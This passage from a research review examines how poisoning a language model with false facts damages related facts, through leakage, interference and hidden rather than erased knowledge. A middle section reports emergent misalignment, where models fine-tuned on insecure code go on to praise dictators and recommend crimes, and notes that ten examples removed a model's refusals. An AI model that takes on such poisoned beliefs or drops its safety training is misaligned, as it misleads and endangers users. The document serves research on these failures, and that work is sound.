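A flip rate measures how many facts a model has lost, but not what it answers instead. The third prediction was that wrong answers should move towards the taught answer. If the model has instead drawn a general lesson from the false fact, its wrong answers should fit that lesson. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues reported their models' wrong answers, so the evidence comes from other experiments, most of which weren't designed to study lost facts.

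### Three patterns of error

Suppose that poisoning changes Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990 and the model then gets other chip makers' founding years wrong. Its answers could follow any of these patterns:

| Company | Correct year | Leakage | Scattered errors | General lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 1969 | 1990 | 1974 | 1966 |
| Intel | 1968 | 1990 | 1959 | 1965 |
| Qualcomm | 1985 | 1990 | 2001 | 1982 |

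With leakage, the model gives the taught answer instead of the right one. Scattered errors suggest noise or general degradation. In the last column, the model's answers make every company three years older, as if it had generalized that chip makers are older than it had previously learned.

A wrong answer can fit more than one pattern. Leakage and the general lesson would both give 1990 for another company founded in 1993. To tell them apart, researchers could teach a second copy of the model that Nvidia was founded in 1987. For AMD, which was founded in 1969, leakage would then give 1987 and the general lesson would give 1963.

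Scattered errors don't rule out interference either. In the one-matrix memory, a company founded in 1993 might start with a score of 1 for 1993, 0 for 1990 and 0.7 for 1999. If its overlap with Nvidia is 0.4, teaching the memory that Nvidia was founded in 1990 changes these scores to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. The memory now answers 1999 because it has the highest score, even though the training didn't change that score. Similarly, in the guessing game, a mixture of answers for the true and false capitals could lead to a third city.

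The model's support for the taught answer is therefore more informative than its final answer. Tian and Rizoiu measured this support for their target facts. After training on 500 false statements per country, their smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but in those cases the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Counting wrong answers would have missed almost all of this change. The same measurement on neighbouring facts would test the third prediction directly.

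### New words in unrelated answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied leakage on a large scale in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They call this leakage priming, a term from psychology for how exposure to one thing influences the response to something related.

They used 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, which ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories and false encyclopedia entries to randomly shuffled words. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with vermilion.

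The model learned each text in a separate run, during ordinary fine-tuning or further pretraining. The text took up one of the eight places in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The researchers then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured how much more probable the keyword *w* had become:

*S* = average over openings *x* of *P*_after(*w* | *x*) / *P*_before(*w* | *x*)

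After learning the text about joy, the model used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sometimes the new word replaced an answer the model had been confident about. The colour of joy implies nothing about the colour of sand, so this looks like leakage. Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts were about another theme, such as countries or jobs. Overlap would explain both results, because a sentence about the colour of joy and a question about the colour of sand both call for a colour as the next word.

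Sun and colleagues tested which of eight measurements, taken before learning, best predicted priming. The measurements included the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original context. Learning the text caused priming when this probability was below about one in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. The relationship held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, in two sizes of PaLM-2 and in both kinds of training. The relationship was already clear after a model had seen a text three times, once every 20 batches.

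The relationship also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword. The researchers tested all of these on the same openings, where the keyword started with the same probability. Differences in starting probability therefore don't explain this result, though they can make a ratio such as *S* misleading, because an improbable word has more room to become more probable.

The second prediction, that damage grows with the error, fits these results if we consider the error over all of training. On the first step, the upward push is almost the same for a word with a probability of one in 1,000 (a push of 0.999) as for one with a probability of one in 100,000 (0.99999). But the less probable word needs a bigger total change, because its score has to rise by 11.5 relative to the alternatives to reach a probability of 50%, compared with 6.9 for the other word and only 2.2 for a word that starts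 at 10%. A bigger total change should also cause more collateral damage.

In that case, priming should grow as the model memorizes the text. It did in PaLM-2 over the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. The one-matrix memory could produce such a result if overlap varied greatly from text to text. We can't tell from the study whether it did, because Sun and colleagues predicted priming from the keyword's probability and didn't measure overlap.

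Another experiment helps rule out ordinary inference as the cause of priming. The researchers put each text in the model's prompt instead of training on it, told the model that the story was true and asked it to list consequences. The link between the keyword's probability and priming became much weaker. If priming came from inferences about the text's meaning, the link should have stayed strong, so the change in the weights seems to matter.

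Priming, though, measures how much more probable new content becomes, not whether the model has lost old facts. If "vermilion" starts with a probability of one in a million and becomes 100 times as probable, the model will still almost never output it.

Qin and colleagues provide a clearer case. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, models tended to answer "Syria" even when asked what language he speaks. Reasoning from the false fact would lead to "Arabic", and Syria isn't a language. The gradient for the edited fact was also much more similar to the gradient for answering "Syria" to this question than to the gradient for answering "Arabic".

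Leakage doesn't explain every error. In Pletenev and colleagues' experiment with ten true facts, the model's wrong answers for most of the lost facts were not among the few answers it overused.

### Lessons that go beyond a single answer

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for the opposite result, a false fact that changes a model's answers to questions about its consequences. For each of 24 false claims, they separately trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents describing a world in which the claim was true. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They asked questions that didn't mention the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs or how much it should budget for equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

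The trained models' answers often fitted the false claim, even on questions several logical steps away from it. A false law of gravity affected their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Leakage of a taught word can't easily explain this, because repeating a taught baking temperature, for example, wouldn't answer a question about a budget. When the researchers edited the weights directly instead, the models often learned one aspect of a claim but not its other consequences. Similarly, the edit to DiCaprio's language produced the taught answer but not what followed from it.

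However, the documents included the claim, its background and its possible implications, so the training may have taught some of these consequences directly. A passage with one altered year gives a model much less to generalize from. Claims that contradicted basic science also had uneven effects. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. If training had consistently revised what the model knew about physics, the model wouldn't have given both responses.

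Slocum and colleagues found that a simpler version of the same training also caused leakage, meaning that models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. After training on a false account of how US regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model could mention the drug in advice about choosing a career in health policy. Models named the implanted subject about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned as when asked what false information. The subject seems to have come up because it was prominent, whether or not the model treated the claim as true.

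The researchers also compared a small Qwen model's internal activity on ordinary web text before and after this training. The average difference strongly reflected the implanted subject, even though the text was unrelated to it. One training run can therefore produce both leakage and answers that follow from the false claim.

Tian and Rizoiu's study of the Australian bushfires shows how hard it can be to identify a general lesson. They trained a Qwen model on the misleading Facebook posts and asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 claims. The models kept repeating the story even when they no longer gave the false figure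 of 183. In a further experiment, models trained on posts that gave the true figure of 24 arrests also claimed that there had been arrests.

The answers form a coherent story, but the posts had stated that story explicitly. The models remembered the gist and lost a detail, which is different from inferring something new about other facts.

### Bad code and bad advice

The best-known example of a model generalizing broadly from narrow training concerns behaviour rather than facts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely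 disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so the stated purpose seems to have made the difference.

Nadaf describes two explanations for the broad effect. In the first, the bad examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them. Training changes a feature that represents that author, and because the model uses the feature on every subject, the change appears everywhere. In the second, which is close to interference, the broad effect is a by-product of gradient descent, because some of the weights that help the model write insecure code also affect its other answers.

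Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code given an educational purpose, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The insecure version pushed the model more strongly towards harmful answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. When Nadaf compared the directions of the steps, ordinary harmless chat pushed the model in the harmful direction more than the insecure code did.

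After 375 steps, stating an educational purpose had not reduced misalignment as expected. A judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This favours the second explanation, but it comes from one model in which misalignment was rare, so it doesn't overturn the original result. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the second explanation, because the harm from a falsehood depended on the kind of text the model learned it from.

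Forgetting may also contribute. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment may be entangled with catastrophic forgetting, because fine-tuning trains a safe model on very different data. A model could start giving harmful answers partly because it has lost some of its safety training. That would fit Nadaf's finding that the original model gave no misaligned answers, while even fine-tuning on the educational code produced some.

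### How one process could produce both patterns

Generalization also depends on shared representations, as the penguin simulation showed. A broad lesson may therefore be interference that changes many related answers together.

A model's errors could look like a general lesson about chip makers even if the model never drew any conclusion about them. The one-matrix memory had a separate output for each year, but a model might instead represent years along a single scale. Lowering Nvidia's year by three would then lower the year of any company that overlaps with Nvidia, in proportion to the overlap. With an overlap of 0.6, AMD's year would fall by 1.8, from 1969 to about 1967.

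Work on emergent misalignment gives this idea some support. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 test prompts through models before training them on harmful data. For each prompt, they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the model's internal activity and its average activity on the training prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training.

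These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts at the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. In the fourth, insecure code, they didn't, and distance still predicted harm. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, but kept the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Format should matter this much if the misalignment comes from overlap with the test questions, but not if it comes from a lesson about an author's intentions.

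Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the narrow effect of training and the broad one. They trained five models on unsafe advice or on flattery in one field and tested them in others. For each pair of fields, the results from all five models fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

Here *p*_trained is the rate of unsafe or flattering answers in the field used for training, and *p*_other is the rate in another field. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope, β, measures how readily the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so when these changes reduced the spread, it was mainly because the model had learned less of the behaviour.

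Changing which layers were trained had a different effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If unsafe answers rose from 50% to 84% in medicine and started at 16% in home repairs, they would reach about 36% in home repairs with the steeper slope but only 26% with the shallower one. Training the first layers gave the steeper slope for all ten pairs of fields with unsafe advice, so how far a lesson spreads depends partly on which layers are trained. Flattery, however, spread about equally well from either set of layers.

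Nadaf tested the role of shared representations more directly. Before any harmful training, the Qwen model had a small set of directions in its internal activity that distinguished reckless from cautious speakers in four unrelated fields. Removing these directions throughout training on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But removing the speaker directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

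### Holding overlap constant

The two accounts make different predictions when overlap and logic point in different directions. If a model has learned that Nvidia was founded in 1990, four kinds of question could tell them apart:

| | The false year implies a new answer | The false year implies no change |
|---|---|---|
| Probably high overlap | How old was Nvidia in 2000? | When was AMD founded? |
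| Probably low overlap | Did Nvidia exist before the Soviet Union broke up? | What is the longest river in Africa? |

If overlap alone determines the damage, both answers in the top row are at risk and both in the bottom row are fairly safe. If the model reasons from the false fact, both answers in the left column should change and both in the right column should stay the same.

The overlaps in this table are guesses. Researchers would have to measure overlap before the training, at the weights that the training will change, and then compare questions with equal overlap about which the model was equally confident. If the implied answers still changed more often, the model would be doing something that overlap doesn't explain. The content of the answers would also help distinguish inference from leakage. For Nvidia's age in 2000, inference gives 10, while leakage might give 1990.

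Two of Qin and colleagues' results come close to such a test, and both support overlap. The edited models' answers followed gradient similarity instead of logic for the negated statement about DiCaprio's citizenship and for the same fact in another language.

However, gradient similarity failed to predict changes in facts that should have stayed the same. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler measure, the cosine between a model's internal activity for two facts at a single middle layer, calculated before editing. Across three models and five editing methods, the cosine's rank correlation with the size of the change in the second fact was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with between 0.31 and 0.69 for gradient similarity.

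Baser and colleagues chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise such correlations. They also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a fact could score highly whether its right answer became more or less probable. Their results show that overlap helps predict how much an answer shifts, but not whether it shifts towards the taught answer or towards something the false fact implies.

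Both studies edited weights directly, and Slocum and colleagues found that direct edits carry over to a fact's consequences much less than training on documents does. A test on edited models could therefore underestimate the role of inference in models poisoned by fine-tuning.

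## Is the lost fact erased or only out of reach?

A model can get a question wrong even though the right answer is still stored in its weights. Suppose poisoning Nvidia's founding year makes a model give 1990 for AMD as well, when the right answer is 1969. The training may have erased the link between AMD and 1969. It may instead have left the link intact but changed the route to it, so that the question no longer activates it. Or the model may have picked up a habit of answering 1990 to any question about a founding year, which outweighs a date it can still retrieve. The fourth prediction was that much of the old association survives. The three possibilities should give different results:

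| Test | Fact erased | Route changed | Answering habit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearn the fact | As slow as a comparable new fact | Faster | Much faster |
| Retrain on other lost facts | Helps only with guessing | Helps if they share the route | Restores many facts at once |
| Rephrase the question | Fails in every wording | Works in some wordings | Works if the wording avoids the habit |
| Read the internal layers | No trace of the right answer | A trace in some wordings | Right answer ahead until the last layers |

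Success on these tests is more informative than failure. If one wording reliably brings back 1969, the model must still store that fact, but if ten wordings fail, another might still work.

### Losing the task but keeping the facts

In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning changes how a model infers which task a prompt calls for. The model may therefore still have an ability that it seems to have lost. The researchers restored some of these abilities by changing the prompt. Later work applied a similar idea to individual facts.

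In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people without adding any new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 other people.

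Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so a model that had lost the facts in the second half couldn't relearn them from the first. Yet accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% in copies saved during those 150 steps, and to 96% in copies saved at the end of the training. Nearly all of the lost facts were therefore still in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of drop in accuracy spurious forgetting.

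The refresher was large, but a much smaller one can restore a general behavior. In another experiment, training on ten examples stopped a Llama model from refusing harmful requests, and then training on ten refusals brought its safety score back to about 99%.

The lowest layers seemed to matter most. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question training, which suggests that they were undoing it. Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping training early raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Freezing was less reliable when a Llama model learned real facts in ten batches. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised the average success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing three lowered it to 56%.

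These results show that a model can suddenly lose access to facts that are still intact, but the experiments with invented people are a poor stand-in for poisoning. The new facts contradicted nothing, and the model stopped answering nearly all of the old questions, whereas poisoning often damages some facts and spares others.

### One shift that hides many facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how training on new facts could hide many old ones without erasing them. It starts from a simple memory in which every key has a shared part, μ, and a part of its own, *e*ᵢ:

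*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ

The two parts have length 1, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The individual parts are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys have an overlap of about α. A small training step on the new facts therefore changes the internal state *h* for every old fact by roughly the same amount:

Δ*h* ≈ −ηα δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new facts all have the same kind of answer, their errors reinforce each other and push every old fact towards those answers. The old facts move together, so the differences between them largely remain.

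The researchers trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then gave it new facts whose answers all came from one half of the possible answers. Recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse therefore came from a shared shift that hid the old facts, while the slow decline came from smaller changes specific to each fact that gradually eroded them.

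They then tested OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, on real facts it already knew. Recall of these facts collapsed when they trained the model on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but then recovered. It also collapsed when they trained the model on real products and their manufacturers, and this time it didn't recover. They suggest that the shift persisted because it kept helping the model, since a type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer. In both cases, they could restore most of the lost facts by removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

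This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can hide untargeted facts in a pretrained model without erasing them, because the repair didn't involve showing the model those facts again. But the new facts were not falsified versions of old ones.

A single false year would be an extreme case of new answers that are all alike. Every training example would favour 1990, so the shift might never reverse. Researchers could test this by removing the strongest direction from a poisoned model's weight changes and asking it about AMD again. This might also undo the poisoning. In the one-matrix memory, the entire weight change lies along a single direction, so removing it would restore Nvidia's true founding year as well as its neighbours'.

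### Inside a poisoned model

*Layer of Truth*, the study by Churina and colleagues, looks inside models trained on false statements. At each layer, the researchers fed the model's internal state straight into its output stage, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. They then subtracted the score for the false answer from the score for the true one. A positive result means that the true answer is ahead. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the average result at or near the last of its 36 layers depended strongly on the share of false statements:

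| Share of false statements | Average lead of the true answer after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | −1.5 |
| 90% | −4.5 |
| 100% | −7.3 |

Preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then suddenly flipped. When all the statements were false, this happened after about 1,000 steps.

When asked which animal runs fastest, the poisoned model still favoured "cheetah" over the false answer "tiger" at layer 24. "Tiger" overtook it at about layer 28 and led by 11.5 at the last layer. If training had replaced the stored fact, "tiger" might have led much earlier.

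The paper's abstract describes the result as overwriting, but its appendix suggests that the poisoning may have disrupted the final choice of an answer without destroying the underlying knowledge. The average scores don't show which account is right, because the middle layers barely favoured either answer even early in training. A score near zero in those layers is therefore weak evidence about whether a fact survived.

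Copying internal states from a clean model into a poisoned one restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked best in the upper layers, where the copied state may already contain the right answer. The result shows that the layers after that point can still pass the answer on, but the poisoned model may no longer store it.

Correct answers became rarer in Russian as well as English, though the Russian errors were more often unclear answers than the falsehood the model was taught. If the training had changed only how the model retrieves the fact from an English question, its Russian answers should have stayed correct.

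All these measurements concern target facts. A neighbour could survive even if the target doesn't, because training pushes directly against the target's true answer but affects the neighbour only through overlap. Targets don't necessarily recover once the false statements stop. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a poisoned model on text that left out the target countries, it named the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not the decisions that relied on them.

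### Measuring what remains

Other researchers have looked for traces of individual facts after a model can no longer answer questions about them correctly. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen model 20 invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. In the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the fact's statement remained.

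How well the model answered questions about an earlier fact also depended far more on how the later facts were taught than on how the earlier one was. It answered 8% to 9% of these questions correctly when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came in varied forms. That would make sense if repetition gave the model a narrow habit of answering. But the surviving log-probability could partly reflect familiarity with the invented names.

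*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) separated memory for a fact from familiarity with its words. Some copies of a Qwen model learned an invented fact, such as the element associated with an imaginary place. Others saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third group learned a wrong answer. All the copies then trained on other new facts for 100 steps, and then on the right answer.

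The copies that had learned the fact before needed about 18% fewer steps than copies learning a comparable fact from scratch, a modest reduction of about 0.7 steps out of nearly 4. The copies that had learned a wrong answer showed no reduction, so practice with the question doesn't explain the advantage. The copies that had learned the fact still slightly favoured the right answer before relearning, but their advantage remained when Zhou adjusted for this.

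Savings, the measure researchers applied to neural networks in 1989, can thus reveal traces of single facts in language models. But recently taught facts may survive less well than those learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger (2024) found signs of this difference in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, where they tested methods for making a model forget chosen facts. One method trained the model on wrong answers, much as poisoning does.

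The researchers applied each method to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on 628 of the facts they had tried to remove, and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that give few clues to one another. For facts from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The researchers also taught the model some invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. When they did this by training it on wrong answers, the retrained model scored below 35% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, little better than the 31% a model could reach without ever having learned them.

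This experiment comes close to testing collateral damage, but the researchers had deliberately tried to remove all the facts they later recovered. No one seems to have published a measurement of savings for untargeted facts after poisoning. Zhang and colleagues never varied the wording of a question, so their results can't show whether a fact was lost or only hidden.

### A test for untargeted facts

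Researchers could adapt Deeb and Roger's method by retraining a poisoned model on a few of the facts it lost by accident and checking whether the others return. The one-matrix memory predicts that the others can return. In the earlier example, where Nvidia and its two neighbours have overlaps of 0.6, poisoning Nvidia leaves both neighbours at (0.4, 0.6), so 1990 scores higher than the correct 1993. Retraining the first neighbour until its output is (1, 0) again moves the second to (0.76, 0.24), which restores its correct answer without any training on it. Nvidia moves only to (0.36, 0.64) and keeps the false year.

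If the memory has never stored a year for a company with the same overlaps, the output for that company starts at (0, 0) and ends at (−0.24, 0.24), so the company still gets 1990. The second neighbour recovers because part of its old answer was still there.

In a language model, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Before poisoning, find facts that the model consistently gets right in several wordings, and similar facts that it always gets wrong.
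2. Poison one unrelated copy of the target fact's text at a time, and record which known facts the model now gets wrong in every wording. A fact that fails only once may return by chance.
3. Divide these lost facts at random into a small set for retraining and a larger set for testing. The two sets should have no answers in common, or the model could improve by repeating the answers it has just practised.
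4. Retrain on the small set, then test the larger set and the facts that the model never knew.

Suppose the model lost 200 facts and the researchers retrain it on 40 of them. If it then recovers 96 of the other 160, the recovery rate is 60%. If the same retraining also leads the model to answer correctly on 10% of the facts it never knew, better guessing may account for about 10 of those 60 points, leaving 50 as evidence of surviving memory.

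The retraining needs controls. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore knowledge that two unlearning methods had seemed to remove. In experiments on unlearned models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences with a similar structure restored more knowledge than training on sentences about the same topic. One copy of the poisoned model should therefore be retrained on unrelated text, and another on questions of the same form about facts it never lost. If all the copies recover equally, the poisoning probably disrupted a general way of answering. If the lost facts return only after retraining on facts that overlap with them, the result would favour interference between particular facts.

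Even if retraining on some lost facts doesn't bring back the others, each may have left its own trace. The researchers should also retrain on lost facts one at a time and compare how many steps they take to learn with how many the model needs for facts of similar difficulty that it never knew. If the lost facts take fewer steps, the researchers could look for the reason by swapping layers between models, as *Lost but not erased* (2026) did with speech models that had forgotten a language. The fourth prediction would fail if the lost facts took as long to learn as the never-known ones and retraining on some of them didn't help the model recover the rest.

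## Do the conditions that weaken interference also weaken the damage?

If catastrophic interference causes the collateral damage, mixing old facts into the training should reduce it, and earlier training on related material should make a model harder to damage. Methods that reduce the overlap between facts should help too. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on language models, but they have rarely checked what happens to the facts related to a single false one.

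### New facts that fit

In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found that catastrophic interference could disappear if they pretrained a small network on random samples from a domain before teaching it new items from the same domain. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, notes that the items in the domain must have a lot of structure in common for this to work. Arbitrary pairs, such as "dax" and "regal", lack that structure, so learning one pair can't prepare a network for the next.

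There are two explanations for the result. French's review suggests that a random sample teaches the network the regularities of the domain, so new items resemble old ones and don't disturb them. *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem* (Robins, 1998) and *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* attribute the benefit to less overlap between the network's hidden patterns. Interference depends on overlap multiplied by error, so lowering either would reduce it. The difference still matters for poisoning, because lower overlap would protect neighbouring facts from true and false statements alike, whereas knowing the regularities helps only if the new statement follows them.

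McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, tested how much it matters whether a new fact fits what a network already knows. McClelland started with the network from the penguin simulation, trained on its original 32 item-relation pairs, and in separate runs taught it about a penguin, a trout that shared the known fish's properties, or a cardinal that shared the known birds' properties. Each run used only two statements, one about what kind of thing the animal is and one about what it can do.

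The network learned about the trout and the cardinal quickly, with little damage to its knowledge of other animals. Learning about the penguin took many more presentations and caused considerable damage. Interleaving slowed learning about all three animals, and there was hardly any damage to prevent for the trout and the cardinal.

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, attribute the difference to which weights change. Each new animal had its own input unit, and changing the weights from that unit affects no other animal. Both statements about the trout push these weights towards the pattern for a fish, so the error disappears before the shared weights change much. For the penguin, "is a bird" and "can swim" push the weights from its input unit in different directions. The network ends up representing the penguin as something between a bird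 and a fish, and training has to change the shared weights to get the answers right.

The total change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In another of McClelland's simulations, the connections that mattered most for learning new facts changed more when the facts fitted what the network had already learned than when they didn't.

Most new facts fit only partly with what a network has already learned. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a simpler network trained on two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. They added a sparrowhawk, which was small like the sparrow, fierce like the hawk, and had one feature of its own. The network's squared error on the sparrowhawk began at 9 and quickly fell to 2.5 as it learned to treat the sparrowhawk as an average bird. It could learn this much even with the shared output weights frozen, and without damage to the other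 items. Removing the remaining error required changing the shared weights. Training on the sparrowhawk alone then severely damaged what the network had learned about the other birds, caused milder damage for the fish, and left the plants unaffected.

### Does a false date fit better than a penguin?

A founding year of 1990 for a chip maker is consistent, in one respect, with what a language model has already learned. The model has learned of other companies founded in 1990, and nothing about chip makers rules that year out. The penguin, by contrast, broke a rule that held for every bird the network had learned. Sun and colleagues found that a text caused little priming if the model had given the text's keyword a probability above about one in 1,000. In the earlier example, the model gave 1990 a probability of 0.02, which is 20 times that threshold.

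But a founding year is also arbitrary. Nvidia's founding year doesn't follow from its being a chip maker in the way that the trout's properties followed from its being a fish. The year is more like the part of the information about the sparrowhawk that the network could learn only by changing shared weights.

Nvidia isn't new to the model, either. The weights used only for the trout held no earlier facts, but poisoning has to replace an answer the model already gives. In McClelland's network, the weights from an animal's input unit help answer every question about that animal. If training on the false year changed similar weights for Nvidia, it could also change the model's answers about Nvidia's founders and headquarters without affecting its answers about other companies.

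Private weights may not be available. The closest equivalent in a language model is the vector that stands for "Nvidia" when the name enters the network. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, LoRA changed matrices that process every input and left these starting vectors frozen. A shared matrix can still act like private weights if Nvidia's key is nearly perpendicular to the others, so interference again depends on how much the keys overlap.

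To test these possibilities separately, researchers could teach one copy of a model that Nvidia was founded in 1990, another that it was founded in 1890, and a third that a company absent from its training data was founded in 1990. If the damage depends on how well the new fact fits what the model already learned, teaching it the 1890 date should do the most damage to its answers about other companies' founding years. If the damage comes mainly from replacing an old answer, teaching it about the unknown company should do the least.

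### Larger models and more pretraining

In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues tested how pretraining and size affect forgetting in image classifiers. Their models learned to recognise five categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, and then five others, such as frogs and ships. A pretrained transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five categories, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, a network without this pretraining lost nearly 40%, but about 5% when it rehearsed old examples.

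Larger networks forgot less only if they were pretrained. Without pretraining, they forgot roughly as much as smaller ones. Pretrained networks kept their advantage even when the researchers stopped their training on the first task early to match the others' accuracy, so a higher starting score doesn't fully explain it.

As the sixth prediction requires, the representations of different categories overlapped less in a pretrained network than in one trained from scratch, and less in larger pretrained networks than in smaller ones. But larger models differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't vary the overlap by itself.

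It is less clear whether the pretraining has to be relevant. The pretraining images included few numerals, so pretrained models might do worst on photographs of house numbers. In transformers, the fitted trend implies that a tenfold increase in size cuts the combined error on two tasks by about half for house numbers and by about 90% for flowers. But in another type of network, size helped more with house numbers than with birds or cars.

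Zhang and colleagues describe distant damage as more persistent in larger models, which seems to conflict with these results. But the overall flip rates in their fact-graph study don't rise with model size, and the two largest models lost a smaller share of facts than the smallest did.

Neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of size alone. The models came from two families and different generations, and each was tested only on facts it already knew. A larger model knows more obscure facts, which may be easier to lose. Ramasesh and colleagues also taught their models new categories, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced old answers. Pretraining may help a model make room for new information but not protect facts that depend on a replaced answer.

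### Which old facts should a model rehearse?

Interleaving protected the old knowledge in the penguin simulation, but it used every old fact. That isn't practical for a language model, so the choice of old facts to interleave matters.

Robins found that rehearsing a small random selection of old items could be enough to preserve earlier learning. The network learned the measurements of 30 iris flowers of one species and then 20 of another, one at a time. During each pass, it also practised five old items chosen at random. It continued to perform very well on the original flowers, although it never practised the whole set at once. Robins concluded that rehearsal should cover a wide range of old items, but that the network needn't practise each one intensively.

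Rehearsal also worked without the original flowers. In a method called pseudorehearsal, Robins fed random inputs to the network before each new item and recorded its outputs. Robins then trained the network to reproduce these outputs while it learned the new item. After 20 new flowers, the network's error on the original ones was about 2% of the error without rehearsal.

McClelland and colleagues proposed choosing old items by their similarity to the new one. For every presentation of the sparrowhawk, they trained their network once on each bird it had already learned, an average of 0.2 times on each fish, and never on the plants. The network learned as well in the same number of rounds as with full interleaving, with only 3.4 presentations per round instead of 9. It learned more slowly when they spread the same number of presentations evenly over all the old items. Robins's random selection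 may have worked so well because all the items were irises, so any old flower was fairly similar to the rest.

#### Popular facts as anchors

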